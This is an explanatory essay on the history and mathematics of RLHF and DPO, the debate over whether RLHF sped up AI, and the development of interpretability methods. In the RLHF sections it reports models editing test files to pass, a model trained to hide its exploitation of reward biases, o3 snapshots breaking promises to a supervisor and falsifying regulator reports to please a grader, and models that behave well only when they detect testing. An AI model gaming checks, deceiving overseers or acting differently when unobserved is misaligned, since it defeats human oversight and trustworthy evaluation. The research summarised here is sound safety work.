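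This objective has an exact solution, in which the best model's probability for each answer is proportional to π₀(*y*|*x*) · e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β). Suppose a model can give only two answers and starts out giving A 20% of the time and B 80%, and A scores 1 higher. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of A by 2.7 and raises its share to about 40%. With β at 0.1, a value Ziegler and colleagues used for summarising news, training multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The model then gives A more than 99.9% of the time, even though a 1-point lead means that only 73% of raters prefer it.

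The optimisation works just as well on the wrong target. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, which trained while the researchers slept, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The researchers had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, in fluent English.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, does without a separate reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, describes it as refining the model with a loss built from the Bradley–Terry model. The trick is to run the exact solution backwards. If the trained model's probabilities depend on the reward, one can recover the reward from the probabilities:

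*r*(*x*, *y*) = β · log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)) + *c*(*x*)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. Substituting this into the loss for the reward model gives a loss for the language model itself:

−log σ(β · log[π(*y_w*|*x*) / π₀(*y_w*|*x*)] − β · log[π(*y_l*|*x*) / π₀(*y_l*|*x*)])

In the example with β at 0.1, A rises from 20% to 99.98% and B falls from 80% to 0.02%. The natural logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is about 1.6 for A and −8.4 for B. Multiplying the difference of 10 by β gives the original gap of 1. Developers can therefore fit the model directly to the comparisons, without reinforcement learning. A later variant, KTO, needs only a judgement of whether a single answer is desirable, such as a thumbs up or down.

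### What the formulas leave out

The winner, *y_w*, is whichever answer the rater chose. Neither loss includes a term for whether the rater was right. If 73% of raters prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, the reward model will learn to score the false answer 1 point higher, and training will make the language model assert it.

Ziegler and colleagues ran into a mild version of this. They told contractors to penalise inaccurate summaries but didn't mention copying. The model learned to copy whole sentences, which are usually accurate and easy for a hurried rater to check. On news articles, 98% of its sentences were copies. Contractors preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts, and the researchers took this as a sign that something had gone wrong. Stiennon and colleagues then trained and monitored their contractors more closely. Those contractors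 agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. But this remedy needs researchers who can recognise a good answer, and the original worry was about tasks where nobody can recognise one.

The reward model also only approximates the raters' preferences. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised harder against it by lowering β, the summaries improved at first but then got worse, until higher predicted scores went with lower human preference. The researchers discovered this by asking people to read the summaries. If a plan were too complicated for people to evaluate, they might have only the predicted score to judge it by.

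The formulas don't include a model's aims either. They score the text of an answer, so two models that write the same answers for different reasons get the same reward. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that illustrates the problem. It exploits known biases in RLHF reward models and hides this. Researchers deliberately trained it that way to test methods for detecting hidden objectives, so it isn't evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a model.

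Finally, the expected reward is an average over the training prompts, where every answer is graded. Neither the reward nor the penalty directly restricts what the model does in other situations, including ones where it can tell that nobody is checking. It may still behave well there, because models often generalise sensibly, but RLHF relies on this without testing for it.

### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

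In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to real requests from its customers, in the project that introduced the phrase "not aligned with their users". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers. The team first trained GPT-3 on demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts, then trained a reward model on rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and then used another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

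Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They also preferred InstructGPT to a version trained only on demonstrations in about 73% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that win rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 1, which was the gain from learning from preferences.

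Other measures improved less evenly. When a task required the model to stick to a given text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but was no less biased on two standard tests. It did worse than GPT-3 on some academic benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues called this drop an "alignment tax" and largely removed it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the fine-tuning. InstructGPT also learned to follow instructions about code, and sometimes in languages other than English, though the fine-tuning contained few examples of either.

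The technique had changed little since researchers used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, but the danger it was meant to address and the standard of success had both changed. Ouyang and colleagues wanted GPT-3 to make up fewer facts, produce less toxic text and follow instructions better, and they judged success mainly by what contractors preferred. They acknowledged that they had aligned GPT-3 to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to human values in general. The experiment did not test whether feedback could still work when raters could not judge the answers.

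In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way. The companies that followed could adopt RLHF as a proven way to build a chatbot, without any interest in amplification or debate. They took the method largely from people who had held the original aim, so the change in meaning is drift rather than just two traditions sharing a name.

### Replacing the human rater

Human raters are slow and expensive, and many of them can't check a difficult proof, so developers have increasingly automated parts of the job. In one approach, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 as constitutional AI, developers write down principles and a language model applies them. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) includes a typical prompt, in which the judging model receives a conversation and two possible replies and must choose the one that better fits a single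 principle, "regardless of how good the answer is from other perspectives". The model's choice then replaces the human rater's in the loss. People still exercise judgement when they write the principles.

For mathematics and programming, developers can often check a model's work automatically. A program compares the final answer with the known solution or runs tests on the code, and the model gets a reward if it passes. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, called reinforcement learning a crucial step in training models for advanced mathematical reasoning and coding. They argued that it amplifies behaviours a model already learned from its original training text.

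These sources of reward are complementary. A test can establish whether a program runs, but not whether an apology sounds sincere. A developer might use checked rewards to improve a model's reasoning, human comparisons to make its replies more helpful, and written principles to decide what it should refuse. The developer can use these rewards in separate stages or add several scores together. In a 2025 chatbot experiment at Meta, Han and colleagues added the rewards for helpfulness and safety to a score that predicted heart reactions. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, had a stage of reinforcement learning that focused on capabilities and did not include safety training. The basic objective stays much the same, but the source of *r* varies.

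Rewards that a computer can check remove one of the original difficulties, because they don't depend on a rater's judgement. But the checks are rarely complete. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both models learned to edit the files containing the tests.

### Learning to please the grader

A model that is honest while its graders reward honesty may be trying to do what its developers want, or only what the graders reward. Its behaviour looks the same either way until what the developers want and what the graders reward differ. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two aims by changing what a model believed about its grader.

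The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, began with trivial matters of coding style. In Python, for example, programmers can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. The researchers generated thousands of fake memos, articles and other documents. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed. If the first copy then writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents described each party's preferences but never how an AI behaved, so the model had no example to imitate.

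The researchers found that they had to set the grader's preference against another party's. In early trials they had described only one party's preference at a time. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and started writing comprehensions.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots from o3's capabilities training, taken before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots favored the grader more over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The balance among the other three changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to anything in the documents.

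They then tried a more serious test, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
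| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 9% shows that the late snapshot could be very honest when it believed honesty was to its advantage. Someone who tested it only under that condition might have concluded that training had made it more trustworthy. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

Redwood's two cheating models were a useful check because Højmark and colleagues had no part in training them. On the comprehension test, one model's average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after it learned to cheat. The other model's rose from 2 to 15, and Redwood had already judged that this model had absorbed the training less strongly. The fake documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that trick.

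This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce the gap between behaviour and aim that the formulas allow, but it's less clear how common the gap is. The trend comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and it may not hold for the version of o3 that OpenAI released after safety training. The run focused on capabilities, so the finding applies more directly to recent reinforcement learning than to the human comparisons of 2017. Training on the documents might have changed the model in other ways, although that wouldn't easily explain why the effect grew between snapshots.

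Newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader, and suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. A model can be aware of its grader without trying to satisfy it, but the drop in reward suggests that the awareness helped the model score well.

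*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) suggests how training could encourage this without anyone intending it. In a toy model, reward depended only on the quality of an action. A separate trait did not affect reward, but it spread when it tended to occur in the better actions. It declined when it tended to occur in the worse ones, and it couldn't spread if no action displayed it at the start. Thinking about the grader could be such a trait. *Physics of RL*, a post based on another toy model, adds the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards helps on almost every task, whereas a trick for passing one kind of test helps only on that kind. The o3 results fit this explanation but don't test it, since Højmark and colleagues did not compare runs with more and less variety.

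### Did RLHF bring dangerous AI closer?

Some people who shared Christiano's worries about AI takeover thought his work had backfired. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum used by alignment researchers, argued in early 2023 that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models. He guessed that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of that.

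Christiano at first found the figure wildly implausible, partly because he was thinking of a narrower kind of investment. Habryka meant total spending on AI of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, including spending inside companies such as Google. Ten billion dollars is 2% to 5% of that, a share Christiano readily accepted, but they still disagreed about how much time the $10 billion represented.

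| Estimate | What it compares with | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Habryka: very capable AI arrives 8–16 weeks sooner | A world without ChatGPT | The extra money goes towards general AI 3–5 times as directly as most AI investment, and there is some chance that ChatGPT greatly intensified competition |
| Christiano: 1–4 weeks sooner | OpenAI not releasing ChatGPT | People would soon have learned from another product how good language models had become |
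| Christiano: a few days sooner | Christiano not doing his 2017–2020 work on RLHF and early language models | He sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years, and others would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially |

Most of the disagreement comes from Habryka's multiplier. Christiano thought that 2% to 5% more investment might speed things up by one or two weeks. Multiplying that by 3 to 5 gives 3 to 10 weeks, and Habryka's small chance of a much fiercer race accounts for the rest. Christiano's estimate for his own work was three tenths of a percent of four years, or about four days. Both men acknowledged that all of these figures are guesses. The four-day estimate covers only Christiano's part in ChatGPT, which could have made little difference even if ChatGPT itself mattered a great deal.

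Christiano thought that training ChatGPT on good example dialogues would have worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good the underlying models already were. The InstructGPT result is some evidence against this, since raters usually preferred the model that had learned from comparisons as well as demonstrations to the one that had learned from demonstrations alone. But the raters' clear preference doesn't show that customers would have rejected the weaker product. The demonstrations Ouyang and colleagues used may also not have been the best alternative to RLHF, because developers can instead train a model on its own most highly rated answers.

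Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023, as a possible example of what a company gets when it uses the next best method instead of RLHF. The example is weak evidence because he relied on another commentator's guess that Microsoft had built the chatbot without RLHF. Another participant replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, saying that it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

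They also disagreed about whether someone else would have done the same work. Christiano said that the team behind ChatGPT, under John Schulman, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka answered that Schulman was himself motivated by safety and might have held back if others had warned him. Habryka knew of only one other laboratory that had built a full RLHF system, Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Other companies later adopted the method, but this doesn't settle the question, because by then ChatGPT's success had given them a reason to copy it.

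Other later events do little to settle the disagreement. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half. Its popularity supports his view that the product was exceptionally important, but not his view that RLHF was the reason. The growing role of checked rewards suggests that RLHF explains less of the more recent progress, since much of the improvement in mathematics and coding no longer depends on human comparisons. Neither development shows how soon another company would have released a popular chatbot. On balance, Habryka seems to have the better case that RLHF mattered to the product, and Christiano the better case that somebody would have used it before long.

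Christiano also doubted that a few weeks' delay would have been worth much. He argued that if developers avoided RLHF, people would underestimate what AI could do and then catch up more abruptly. He thought most useful safety research would come when researchers could study systems that were close to dangerous, and a faster catch-up would leave less time for that work.

Another objection was that RLHF hides problems by training away their visible symptoms. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without it, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic cases of a model misleading its overseers. The o3 study partly supports both sides. Reinforcement learning produced a real example of a model siding with its grader, but researchers needed thousands of fake documents to elicit it.

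The benefit Christiano had originally hoped for took longer to arrive than he expected. He had thought debate and breaking tasks into parts would start to give interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but later said he had underestimated the required model size by a factor of about 100. He regarded this as the best argument against the value of his early work, because researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent those years on methods that worked with smaller models.

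## How interpretability split between attribution and reverse engineering

Researchers were already highlighting the pixels behind a classifier's decision in 2013, too early for the technique to have come from safety researchers' proposals to look inside neural networks for signs of danger. People often say it did, as though interpretability had followed the same path as RLHF, which passed from people worried about AI takeover to companies that wanted better products. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020, while working at OpenAI, partly to distance his own research from pixel highlighting.

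The safety aim was real, though. In a text he wrote for a 2021 funding call, Olah said he wanted to turn trained networks back into algorithms that people can read, so that auditors could "catch unanticipated safety problems". Testing finds the problems developers expect, and human feedback may fix them, but neither helps much with problems nobody thought to test for, such as a model that behaves well only because it recognises that it is in training. Programmers find unexpected faults in ordinary software by reading the code, and Olah hoped auditors could do the same with a network.

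In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), Christiano gave a similar reason for his enthusiasm. He feared that a powerful AI would deliberately do something destructive, and thought that even partly understanding its thinking would give people a clearer warning.

### Scoring the inputs

Attribution means scoring how much each input or internal component contributed to a model's output. One of the simplest versions is the saliency map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman computed for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They calculated the gradient of the network's score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel. This gradient measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed very slightly. For each pixel, they took the largest absolute gradient across the three colour channels, then plotted the results as an image. Computing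 the gradients takes a single backward pass through the network, the same operation that developers use in training.

Simonyan and his co-authors wanted to know what image classifiers had learned, and they also used saliency maps to locate objects. Their method had an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 contest, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but they had trained their network without data on where objects were. They weren't trying to make dangerous AI safer, so later users of saliency maps weren't abandoning a safety goal.

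Gradients have a blind spot, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated with a tiny network:

f(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. As *x* rises from 0 to 1, f also rises from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 for any larger *x*. Suppose *x* is 2, and compare it with a baseline of 0, which represents the absence of any input. The output has risen from 0 to 1, and only *x* could have caused this. But f is flat at 2, so its gradient there is 0, and a saliency map would assign *x* an importance of 0.

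Sundararajan and his co-authors proposed to add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline *x′* to the input, a method they called integrated gradients. The score for input number *i* is:

(*x_i* − *x′_i*) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*x_i* dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. The two match because the scores for all the inputs always add up to the change in output between the baseline and the actual input.

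The intended uses were mostly practical. A developer might debug a network, or a doctor might see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis and decide how far to trust it.

### Changing what happens inside

Activation patching applies a similar question to the inside of the network, and answers it by experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model retrieves this fact, a researcher would:

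1. run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations, the numbers that its components compute along the way;
2. run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones;
3. measure how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris";
4. repeat this for every component of interest.

The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a large shift points to a component that handles landmarks or facts about them. Components that recognise English or a statement about location do the same thing on both prompts, so they won't show up, even if the model couldn't answer without them.

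In the small network, *x* can stand for an internal activation that equals 2 in the "clean" run and 0 in the "corrupted" run. Copying the 2 into the corrupted run changes the output from 0 to 1, so the effect is 1. This requires no assumption about slopes because the network actually runs with the new value.

The drawback is the cost of a separate run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculated that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, had already proposed a cheap approximation:

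effect ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient in the corrupted run

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every component at once. Nanda estimated that this reduces computation about 30,000-fold for the attention heads of GPT-2 XL, which move information between words, on a prompt of 100 tokens.

In the small network, the difference between the activations is 2 and the slope at 0 is 1, so attribution patching gives 2, twice the true effect. The estimate is too high because it extends the initial slope across the whole difference, but the function levels off halfway. If the clean activation were 10, the estimate would be 10 and the true effect would still be 1. Kramár and colleagues take the gradient in the clean run instead, which wrongly gives 0 here, as a saliency map does.

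| Method | Calculation for *x* = 2, baseline 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Slope at 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 × average slope between 0 and 2 | 1 |
| Activation patching | f(2) − f(0) | 1 |
| Attribution patching, gradient at the baseline | 2 × slope at 0 | 2 |
| Attribution patching, gradient at the clean input | 2 × slope at 2 | 0 |

This failure also happens in large models. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching missed many important components because attention heads were working in a flat region, where large changes have an effect but small ones have almost none. They recovered most of these components by recalculating the attention step exactly and approximating only what comes after it.

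### Which score is right?

Integrated gradients and activation patching agree in the example because it has only one input. With two inputs, they can disagree. Sundararajan and his co-authors considered a network that outputs the smaller of two numbers. The baseline is 0 for both numbers and the actual inputs are 1 and 3, so the output is 1. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, because the second is always larger along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley–Shubik, a rival method from economics, gives each number half the credit. The researchers admitted that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

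Patching the same network gives two further answers. Copying either the 1 or the 3 alone into the baseline leaves the output at 0, because the other number is still 0, so by this test neither number matters. Setting either number to 0 in the actual input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so by this second test each number accounts for the whole effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda call the first procedure denoising and the second noising. Denoising shows whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising shows whether it is necessary to maintain it. When a behaviour needs several components together, as here, noising finds all of them and denoising may find none. When any one of several components is enough, denoising finds all of them and noising may find none.

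Language models contain backups of this kind. In one well-studied task, a model reads "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and has to supply "Mary". If researchers disable an attention head that normally supplies the name, another head that had contributed little starts supplying it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. An auditor who switched off one component at a time could therefore badly underestimate a dangerous mechanism that had a backup.

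### The sanity checks of 2018

A different problem with saliency maps was that they could look convincing even when they had nothing to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods in two ways. First they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions ought to change. Then they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

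Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. The result for integrated gradients was mixed. Randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for and against the decision, but a viewer could still make out the shape of a bird in the map.

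Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. People find a neat outline of a bird persuasive because they can see the bird, so they may think the map explains a decision when it has mostly copied the picture. Adebayo and colleagues argued that if an explanation stays the same after the diagnoses on a set of CT scans are randomly reassigned, it can't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

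*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the outcome of the randomisation tests depends on the task. On images constructed to contain several objects, guided backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did. The 2018 experiment is therefore good evidence that a plausible map can be uninformative, but weaker evidence about which methods are best. Vision researchers still use this kind of test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it as a routine check on a new image classifier. Work on saliency has thus continued with its own aims and somewhat stricter checks.

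Scepticism about saliency maps was a major reason for the name "mechanistic interpretability". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) quotes Olah's recollection that a senior colleague at Google Brain, put off by saliency maps, told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted people like this colleague to realise that he was doing something else and to take a second look. The reverse engineers thus deliberately separated their work from attribution.

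### Reading algorithms off the weights

Between March 2020 and April 2021, Olah's group at OpenAI published a series of articles on "circuits", small groups of connected neurons that carry out a recognisable step of computation. In one of their best examples, the researchers worked out how a set of neurons in an image classifier detects curves, then wrote a replacement for them by hand.

Christiano thought this was the right kind of test, because people who understand part of a network should be able to replace it with their own version without making the network worse. Deleting the curve neurons lowered the classifier's accuracy by 3.3%, and the hand-written version recovered about half of the loss. Christiano pointed out that the experiment was small and preliminary, and that curves might be one of the easiest things in the network to understand. Still, a saliency map couldn't meet this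 standard even partly, because it doesn't describe a computation that anyone could rebuild.

After moving to Anthropic, members of the group turned to language models. In 2021 they gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, comparing it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They soon described "induction heads", pairs of attention heads that help a model continue a pattern. Given "ABABA", the heads locate an earlier A and the B that followed it, then raise the probability that B comes next.

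### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

By 2024 it was hard to say what made interpretability research mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings in use.

| Meaning | What counts | An example that this meaning lets in |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mechanisms | Work showing how steps inside a model cause its output | Induction heads |
| Any look inside a model | Work describing a model's weights or activations, with or without causal evidence | A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to detect, say, a word's part of speech from the activations |
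| Work from one community | Anything by researchers who came in through Olah's circle or the alignment movement | A forum post by one of them, whatever its method |
| All interpretability | Any research on explaining AI, especially language models | A study by linguists who have never considered AI takeover |

The second meaning grew out of the first, since reverse engineering a network requires looking inside it. But the difference matters for safety, because a probe may show that a model's activations contain some piece of information without showing that the model uses it. Some researchers want to narrow the word to explanations that run from input to output. An explanation based on induction heads wouldn't qualify, because it leaves out how the model recognises that the text is a repeating pattern.

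The third and fourth meanings describe people rather than methods, so they need a different explanation. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace them to a meeting of two communities. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, had been studying the insides of language models since at least 2016. They had a popular workshop from 2018 and a track at their main conference from 2020. They used probes, studied attention and individual neurons, and sometimes intervened on the network to check their findings. Circuits were new in computer vision, where interpretability mostly meant saliency. But when Olah's group moved to language models, NLP researchers were already pursuing much the same goals.

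Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether. They had often entered the field because of arguments that language models posed an existential risk. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, and many NLP researchers didn't know this group existed. Some people in the alignment community opposed publishing more widely because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities.

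The result was a lot of rediscovery and some irritation. Yonatan Belinkov, an NLP researcher, complained that one paper ignored about five years of work on its topic. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Nanda's 2022 guide to the field credited activation patching to a paper from that year, although two other groups had used it on neural networks in 2020. The guide counted the technique as mechanistic but not the paper, which had used it to edit facts stored in a model. Nanda didn't strictly define the field but wrote that it "feels distinct" and had its own culture and taste in research.

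### Did NLP researchers adopt the name for the money?

Saphra and Wiegreffe think that funding and student interest encouraged NLP researchers to call their work mechanistic. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, had given millions to mechanistic interpretability. Students heard about the field at campus societies that discussed existential risk. When Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked people about to start PhDs what excited them most, they overwhelmingly said mechanistic interpretability.

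Some of the money went to researchers on the other side of the split. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $562,128 over two years for interpretability research by David Bau, a professor at Northeastern University. Bau co-wrote the fact-editing paper that Nanda had called non-mechanistic in his guide.

This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't quite establish it. Most of the evidence consists of social media posts, a list of grants and informal observation, and nobody has checked whether researchers who received such money relabelled work they were already doing. NLP researchers may also have adopted the new word simply because so many other people were using it.

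The use of "mechanistic" for all interpretability may not have spread far beyond the circles that study language models. For *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched an academic database for publications from 2024 and found 960 on "interpretable machine learning" but only 23 that combined "mechanistic interpretability" with "machine learning". These counts leave out forum posts and papers on mechanistic work that don't use the phrase.

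The meaning of "mechanistic" has mainly widened. The term began as a name for reverse engineering with a safety purpose, and now also covers work done for other purposes, such as linguistics or curiosity. Much of that work would exist under another name if Olah had never coined the term. The safety researchers mostly kept their aim as researchers with other aims joined them, so it would be misleading to call this change dilution.

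*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a long review of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, including Saphra, is the latest attempt to clarify the vocabulary, and it brings both communities together. It requires mechanistic work to engage with a model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them, which is close to Olah's original idea. But its formal definition, given later, requires only that researchers examine a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. A probe with no causal test would meet that definition but not the earlier requirement.

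### Attribution comes back

The return of gradients is perhaps the clearest sign that reverse engineering had turned into attribution. Attribution patching, a gradient method, soon did very well at finding circuits, the reverse engineering community's central task. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy used it to estimate the importance of every connection in a network, then removed the least important ones. The remaining circuit was better than those found by existing automated methods.

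Integrated gradients, which Google researchers developed in 2017 to explain predictions, have also returned, now as a way to correct a tool for finding circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) looks for circuits with a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the clean one. In the small network, the slopes at four evenly spaced points, 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is one half, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct answer of 1. The word "attribution" came back in 2025, when Anthropic published "attribution graphs", which trace how features inside a model contribute to a particular word of its output.

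Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the community has given up its early distinction between mechanistic work and saliency. This is true of the methods, but researchers still largely want the same thing from them, so the change isn't drift. Nanda presented attribution patching as a way to find candidate components, which researchers would then check with real interventions. He worried more about missing components than about false alarms, because the later checks would catch the false alarms. Kramár and colleagues also rank components by estimated effect and then patch the top ones.

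The better distinction is between scores that researchers investigate further and scores that they don't. A heat map over a sentence shows which words mattered to an answer, but not what the model did with them. Barez and colleagues put input attribution outside mechanistic interpretability for this reason, but accept that the two overlap once researchers apply the same calculations to a model's internal layers.

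### The turn to practical tests

In 2021, Olah set the very ambitious goal of fully reverse engineering a modern network. At the time, researchers had come closest with InceptionV1, an image classifier in which they understood about 30% of the neurons. The largest circuit they had worked out had around 50,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a language model.

He expected one of the main obstacles to be neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Suppose an auditor finds that a neuron for "female" makes a neuron for "nurse" more active and one for "doctor" less active, which looks like bias. If the "female" neuron also responds to wheels and trees, and the "nurse" neuron also responds to cars and waterfalls, the connection between them could have many other explanations.

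Researchers made progress on this with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break activations down into many more features, most of them inactive at any moment. By mid-2024 researchers could extract millions of features from large models, and people could recognise and name many of these features. But Barez and colleagues warn that many such features may have no causal effect on what the model does.

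In 2025 some of the field's leading figures changed course. Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead. He no longer saw a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. He also called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective.

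Nanda and his team set out the new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They now choose problems that seem important for making very capable AI go well, and measure progress on "proxy tasks", which are practical problems they can test on today's models. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new techniques only after these fail. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that 30 to 60 people worked full-time in this style. Wiblin said the whole field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds.

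Researchers still worry about the same danger Olah did, and they study today's models as stand-ins for more capable ones. But their standard of success has dropped from a complete account of a network to a measurable improvement on a chosen task. This counts as drift, though they still hold the original aim and say openly what they have given up.

Someone has to think of a problem before building a proxy task for it, so the proxy-task approach suits the problems that Olah called known. It may still turn up surprises, and the team leaves room for time-limited exploration driven by curiosity. But it doesn't offer an auditor anything like a code review of the whole model.

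Other researchers still argue for complete causal understanding, even if it takes great resources. Christiano made one of the better arguments for this in 2021. He thought that if people could learn to explain small pieces of a network really well, they could probably automate the same steps and apply them to the largest models. He said he would change his mind if people explained many small circuits and the work didn't get any easier. Nanda's pessimism is some evidence that it hasn't become easier, but it is one experienced researcher's judgement, and AI systems that can do much of the explaining are very recent.

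### How far auditors can catch unexpected problems

Companies now use interpretability in the checks they run before releasing a model. A model may recognise a test and behave well because of it. To get around this, researchers use steering, in which they find a pattern of activation associated with being tested, subtract it while the model runs, and see whether the model behaves worse. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) drew on Anthropic's work of this kind with a Claude Sonnet model, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods. Anthropic's later findings about grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 also came from examining internal activity.

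These are successes for the original aim, because testing only the models' answers might well have missed what the researchers found. However, the researchers were looking for specific problems that people had worried about for years, such as models recognising tests or trying to please their graders.

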